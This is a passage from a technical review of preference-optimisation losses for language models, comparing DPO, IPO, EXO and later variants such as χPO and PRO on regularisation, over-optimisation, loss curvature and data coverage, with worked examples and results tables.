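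But the same β regularises IPO more strongly than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues write IPO's loss as (βh − 1)², so their β is twice the τ in IPO's usual formula, and the target margin is 1/β. With the same β, DPO moves the policy about twice as far as IPO when preferences are nearly even, and further when they are not. Some of IPO's advantage therefore comes from stronger regularisation, which DPO could also have had with a larger β.

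IPO's bounded margin helped limit how far the policy moved, but the experiments do not show that IPO produced better answers than a well-tuned DPO. IPO also over-optimised on the smaller models, and in the tests by Shi and colleagues it declined in much the same way as DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in these methods to how little the data constrain the policy. IPO's finite target margin does not remove this problem, because IPO, like DPO, does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the training pairs.

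Model size made a larger difference than the choice of loss. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences with the same settings, began to over-optimise almost at once, and performed far worse than the other two models under every loss. It also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting DPO's loss for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so longer answers were not the only cause.

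The usual training statistics were of little use for finding the peak win rate. For DPO and the hinge loss, how accurately the implicit rewards ranked pairs had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better. To find the best checkpoint, a developer has to generate responses and have them judged.

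EXO can over-optimise as well. When Ji and colleagues tried different values of β_π on dialogue, lowering it kept raising EXO's win rate according to the reward model, but below 0.5 GPT-4 judged the responses to be worse. Those runs trained EXO with a reward model. For EXO trained on preference pairs, the summary and dialogue tests do not measure how quality changes with KL divergence, so they cannot show whether its finite target margin protects against over-optimisation.

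### Squared and logistic losses

Even with sensible coefficients, the shape of the loss could affect how well training works. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) argue in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that IPO's squared loss has an advantage over DPO's logistic loss because it has the same upward curvature everywhere.

Let z again be the margin multiplied by the method's coefficient. A squared loss, (z − c)², has a second derivative of 2 for every z. DPO's loss, −log σ(z), has a second derivative of σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10. On a pair with unanimous labels, DPO's loss is within 0.007 of its lower limit for every z above 5, so a nearly minimal loss leaves the margin nearly undetermined. The squared loss is that close to its minimum only when z is within 0.08 of the target c.

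Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound on the KL divergence between a loss's ideal policy and a policy that nearly minimises the loss, which is tighter when the loss curves more strongly. They assume that the model can represent the ideal policy, that the data cover the responses this policy favours, and that all log-probabilities stay within a fixed range. The last assumption rules out DPO's infinite margins, but a wide range still weakens the bound for DPO because its loss is very flat at the edges.

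The paper also reports a small study on a standard summarisation benchmark. The squared loss did better than the logistic loss, which the paper attributes to its curvature. Leaving the reference policy out of the log-ratios made the results slightly but consistently worse.

The theorem alone does not show that IPO should give better answers, because each loss has a different ideal policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's ideal policy is the RLHF optimum. IPO's squared loss gives a policy of that form when the preference probability is a linear function of the reward difference, ½ + [r(y) − r(y')]/2. A tighter bound means training gets closer to the loss's ideal policy, which helps only if that policy is a good one.

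Curvature cannot be the only reason that one loss does better than another. EXO's pair loss curves downwards when a pair has moved the wrong way, so it lacks the property that is supposed to help IPO, but EXO still beat DPO in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

IPO's good results come mostly from summarisation. It did better than DPO in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, over-optimised less on Reddit posts, and also won when Calandriello and colleagues used it with fresh samples to train a model to summarise news. Its weaker results come mostly from general chat. The task could explain the difference, but these experiments also used different models, judges and coefficients.

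## Whether IPO and EXO are still forms of DPO

When trained on preference pairs, IPO and EXO keep most of DPO's method but change the margin that training aims for. EXO with a reward model changes more of the method but keeps the goal DPO took from RLHF. The table compares six features.

| Feature | DPO | IPO | EXO on pairs | EXO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | No | No |
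| Separate reward model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loss depends on the policy only through h | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through all the margins among K responses |
| Reference policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry model | Yes | No | Implicit in the smoothed label | Only in training the reward model |
| Optimal policy | RLHF's, if the Bradley-Terry model holds | RLHF's with win rates as rewards | Neither of these in general | RLHF's |

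IPO and pair EXO would count as variants of DPO if DPO is defined by its method, because all three fit the policy to labelled pairs through h alone. Under a definition based on DPO's optimal policy, EXO with a reward model would count, but IPO and pair EXO would not.

### How their developers see it

Ji and colleagues count IPO as an extension of DPO. They group it with methods that resample the training data or rank longer lists of responses, and write that all of these are "still based on the formation of DPO". They present EXO as a separate approach that optimises the RLHF objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead treat DPO and IPO as two cases of ΨPO with different choices of Ψ.

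Both accounts describe the derivations correctly. DPO and IPO compare two responses so that the normalising constant cancels, while EXO normalises over a sample of K responses. When K is 2, normalising over the sample is equivalent to comparing the two responses, and pair EXO differs from DPO only in the direction of the KL divergence and in label smoothing.

A derivation is weak evidence of what a loss does, because the same loss can be derived in several ways. In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues derived DPO's loss from an assumption about Gaussian data, without using RLHF. They did this to argue that a loss's behaviour in use matters more than the assumptions that led to it, not because they believe preferences are Gaussian.

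The same paper gives some independent support to EXO's criticism of DPO. In a problem with three responses, DPO learnt almost the same policy as RLHF with the true reward. With the same weight-decay penalty added to both, the policies moved apart as the penalty grew. The paper compares this gap to the one between fitting a restricted policy by forward KL and by reverse KL.

### A family of classification losses

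Six of the seven people who wrote the IPO paper also worked on *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which puts IPO and DPO in one family. It treats learning from preferences as classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label is +1 or −1 depending on which one was preferred, and the prediction is the difference between their rewards. Counting wrong predictions gives a loss that jumps between two values and is hard to minimise, so the usual approach is to minimise a convex function f of the prediction instead. Replacing the reward difference with βh gives a loss on the policy, f(βh).

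With z = βh, DPO uses the loss f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and IPO uses f(z) = (z − 1)², with β equal to twice IPO's usual τ. SLiC, an earlier alignment method, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). Other classification losses, such as AdaBoost's e^(−z), give methods that nobody had yet tried.

Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any of these losses gives the same policy as RLHF with a reward model fitted by that loss. IPO is therefore RLHF with a reward model fitted by least squares. If the two responses are independent draws from μ, the fitted reward is twice the average win rate plus a constant, and RLHF with that reward gives IPO's optimal policy. The result follows from the correspondence between policies and implicit rewards and doesn't require f to be convex, so it also holds for pair EXO, which is equivalent to RLHF with a reward model fitted by EXO's loss and a KL coefficient of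 β_π.

The family also shows how a loss on pairs keeps the policy near the reference. Close to h = 0,

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f'(0)βh + ½f''(0)β²h².

Since f'(0) is negative, the term in h rewards movement towards the preferred response, while the term in h² penalises movement in either direction. Every smooth loss in the family therefore behaves like IPO at the start of training, with a coefficient of β|f''(0)/f'(0)|. The ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)| is 1 for IPO, 0.5 for DPO and 1/z* for pair EXO, which is 0.14 when ε is 0.001. EXO therefore restrains the policy least of the three at equal β.

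As the policy moves further from its starting point, the tail of f matters more. DPO's loss and the exponential loss keep widening the margin, though ever more weakly. The hinge loss stops widening it once it reaches the target, and IPO's squared loss pushes it back down if it goes past the target. Pair EXO's loss also pushes it back, but so weakly that in practice it behaves like the hinge loss.

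The penalty on h² averages over pairs from the data, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF's objective, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over responses from the policy. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradients of the two penalties would point in the same direction. With fixed data, the policy can stay close to π_ref on the recorded responses and drift from it on others. In one set of summarisation runs, the squared penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30. The two moved together less closely when β was small.

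Tang and colleagues also trained summarisation models with six losses and many values of β, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence. IPO peaked at a β of about 1 and DPO at about 10. In a second test, PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again differed little when each used a suitable β.

These results suggest that choosing between DPO and IPO mainly means choosing how strongly to regularise. They don't include EXO, which outperformed DPO on film reviews even at equal KL divergence, so its lead there doesn't fit this pattern.

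Pair EXO is not convex in h, which would strictly exclude it from the family, but this is a poor reason to put EXO in a separate class. One of the six losses, the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^z)², isn't convex either, because it stays between 0 and 1 and only constant functions are both bounded and convex everywhere. It still performed much like the others.

### A family of divergences

Han and colleagues group the methods differently, deriving DPO and EXO from the formula given earlier,

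(1 − ε) f(σ(z)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−z)/ε).

With f(u) = −log u, the denominators add only constants, so the loss is smoothed DPO, which becomes plain DPO as ε goes to zero. With f(u) = u log u, the factors 1 − ε and ε cancel outside the logarithms, which gives EXO's pair loss.

The more general theory compares distributions over whole responses. Han and colleagues prove that as K, the number of responses per prompt, goes to infinity, training with each choice of f minimises the corresponding divergence between the tempered policy and its target. This extends the two limits that Ji and colleagues proved for EXO and DPO. Both results have the same weakness, which is that they assume unlimited responses per prompt, while the data usually contain two.

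Han and colleagues chose their preferred divergence by comparing win rates, although they argue that their approach is more principled than choosing a convex function by trial. For the larger benchmarks, they replaced the log-ratios with length-averaged log-probabilities and a fixed margin, as SimPO does. That version has no reference policy, so the proof that their method approaches π* no longer applies. They use IPO only as a baseline and don't derive it from their formula.

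### A wider family and its limits

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, define a family broad enough to contain DPO, IPO and pair EXO. Write ρ(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y). A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

ψ(m(ρ(y_w)) − m(ρ(y_l))),

where m is any increasing function and ψ is quasi-convex, meaning that it never rises before its minimum or falls after it. The function ψ can also depend on a coefficient such as β. If m is the logarithm, the loss is a function of h.

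Pair EXO qualifies as a form of DPO because its slope changes sign only once, at z*. EXO with a reward model does not qualify because, even with two responses, its target margin depends on the difference between their rewards, so no single ψ works for every pair.

Hu and colleagues prove two limits on the family, under assumptions they describe as mild. One applies when the reference policy is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. Minimising a loss in the family then cannot improve the policy where it is poor without making it worse where it is optimal.

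By their standard, a good policy gives responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them. Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and 80% of people prefer the first response in each case, so its ideal probability is 0.80. The reference policy gives it a probability of 0.80 on one prompt and 0.20 on the other. With every coefficient set to 1 and ε set to 0.001, the optimal probabilities are as follows.

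| Policy | Prompt that starts at 0.80 | Prompt that starts at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| IPO | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| EXO on pairs | 0.996 | 0.94 |

All three losses move both prompts by the same margin, whatever the starting point. DPO would reach 0.80 on the poor prompt at β = 0.5, but it would also raise the good one to 0.98.

Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Under RLHF's objective, a reference policy is optimal only if all its responses have the same reward. In that case, people would be evenly split on every pair, and all three losses would leave the policy unchanged. RLHF with a small β is designed to favour the better response more strongly than people's votes do, so this isn't a fault for users who want that behaviour.

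The other limit is that no loss in the family can move smoothly, as its coefficient changes, from the reference policy to the policy that matches people's preferences. As β or τ approaches zero, DPO and IPO instead approach a policy that always gives the most preferred response. Hu and colleagues tested this with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a coefficient of 0.00001, DPO and IPO both gave almost all the probability to the first.

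Hu and colleagues propose a method outside the family, which they call EXPO and which has no connection with EXO. One version minimises

log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) + λ KL(π_ref‖π),

averaged over the data. The first term compares the policy's own probabilities with people's preferences, without the reference policy. On a prompt where the reference is already ideal, both terms have their minimum at the same policy, so nothing changes. EXPO needs neither reinforcement learning nor a reward model, so a method can avoid both without using DPO's implicit reward.

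### Win rates in DPO and IPO

A decomposition of DPO's loss shows a closer link between DPO and IPO. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, consider pairs drawn independently from μ, with enough labels to show the true preferences. DPO's loss then has the same gradient as

−β E_μ[(p(y) − ½) log π(y)] + ½ E_μ[KL(½‖σ(βh))],

where p(y) is the average win rate and KL(½‖σ(βh)) is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(βh). People's preferences appear only in the first term, which raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time. The second term penalises margins in either direction.

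IPO's loss splits in the same way. After rescaling, both losses contain −E_μ[(p(y) − ½) log π(y)], and only their penalties differ:

- DPO: E_μ[log cosh(βh/2)]/(2β)
- IPO: (τ/4) E_μ[h²]

The two penalties are nearly equal for small margins when τ = β/4. For large margins, DPO's penalty grows in proportion to h and IPO's in proportion to h². If a pair's labels are unanimous, the reward for widening its margin also grows in proportion to h. DPO's penalty always grows more slowly than this reward, so widening the margin always lowers DPO's loss, and the optimal margin is infinite.

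Pair EXO doesn't split like this. Subtracting the loss on a pair with the opposite label from its loss with the original label gives −βh for DPO, −2h/τ for IPO and −z* tanh(β_π h/2) for EXO. The DPO and IPO results are multiples of h, which is the difference between two terms, one for each response, so the effects of many pairs combine into an average win rate. EXO's result is nonlinear in h, so its optimal policy can depend on which responses beat which, even when their average win rates are the same. In this respect IPO is closer to DPO than EXO is.

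### Responses that the data leave out

The DPO, IPO and pair EXO losses each depend only on h, so adding the same constant to log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) leaves them unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this weakness likelihood underdetermination. In the example of "blue" and "green", both trained policies below have a margin of 2.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
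| blue (preferred) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| green (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Anything else | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

None of the three losses distinguishes policy A from policy B, which usually says something else entirely.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty in their decomposition. If μ can produce every response, the full penalty is zero only when the policy equals the reference. In practice, DPO computes the penalty only on the labelled pairs, but developers can extend it to other responses because it doesn't use the labels. There are too many unlabelled responses to list, so Guo and colleagues treat them all as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

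Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) has an optimum only for suitable settings. At that optimum, ρ is highest for the preferred response, lower for the hyper response and lowest for the rejected response. Policy A meets this condition, with values of 1.49 for "blue", 0.76 for everything else and 0.20 for "green". Policy B does not, because ρ is 0.61 for "blue" and 1.33 for everything else.

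But a fall in both likelihoods is not always a mistake. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that a data set may contain only mediocre responses. A network can sometimes learn from comparing them that a better response exists. Making that response more likely then requires lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. Without that ability to generalise, DPO can make poor responses more likely.

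In the main result of the same paper, Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need data with global coverage to be sure of approaching the optimal policy. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference policy. Reinforcement learning needs such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the current policy and can control the divergence directly. The analysis assumes bounded rewards and the Bradley-Terry model.

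For language models, global coverage can hold only with a constant C too large to be useful. If there are 10^94 possible responses of twenty tokens, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−94 or less, so C must be at least 10^94. The constant in the weaker condition can also be very large, so that condition doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will work well.

Song and colleagues also prove that a policy trained by these offline methods can have infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though the original objective penalised that divergence. A language model's reference policy gives every string some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be large. Suppose a policy moves 99% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of e^(−100) and keeps the reference policy's proportions among all the others. The KL divergence is then about 99,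 yet every margin in the data is zero. This argument applies to pair EXO too.

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the current policy's own responses, so it needs new samples but no new labels. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO.

EXO with a reward model can cover more responses than a fixed set of pairs, but it draws them only from π_ref, so it may still miss a response that the model has come to produce often during training.

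### A one-line change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attack the coverage problem without sampling anything new. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log ρ in DPO's loss with ρ + log ρ:

−log σ(β[h + ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)]).

They also cap the expression inside the sigmoid. The extra terms come from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty in RLHF's objective. Up to a constant, this divergence is half the average of ρ over the policy's own responses, so it rises steeply when the policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives.

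With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as the reference does. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 (1 + 1/β), up to a constant factor.

χPO's loss no longer depends on h alone. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss is 0.598 for both policy A and policy B above, while χPO's is lower for A, which kept "blue" likely (0.542), than for B (0.575).

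Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels χPO needs depends on how well the data cover a good policy, not on how well they cover the worst-covered policy the model could learn. They also construct a problem in which χPO's shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, while DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n, whatever the value of β. At these rates, increasing n from a thousand to a million divides χPO's shortfall by about 32 and DPO's by 2. The guarantee for χPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a network that can represent the optimal policy for χPO's objective.

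In a small test on Reddit summaries, the two methods had these win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training is long or regularisation is weak.

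How researchers describe a method is a poor guide to how much of DPO it keeps. Huang and colleagues call χPO a one-line change to DPO, but it changes both the optimal policy and the quantity that the loss depends on. The pair EXO loss still depends only on h, although Ji and colleagues present EXO as a departure from DPO.

### "Stabilised" and "multi-preference"

IPO's target margin stays finite when labels are unanimous, so it could be called a stabilised DPO, but "bounded" would be more accurate because training can still go wrong. A small τ still allows large margins, and IPO constrains unlabelled responses no more than DPO does.

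The label "multi-preference" suits EXO less well. EXO's pair loss uses one preference between two responses. Its general loss uses K responses, but a reward model scores each one separately, so the loss contains no set of preferences. The number of responses doesn't distinguish EXO from DPO either, because Ji and colleagues also extended DPO to K scored responses for their comparison. "Reverse-KL DPO" describes the pair loss better. When EXO uses a reward model, it has more in common with the reward model distillation of Fisch and colleagues.
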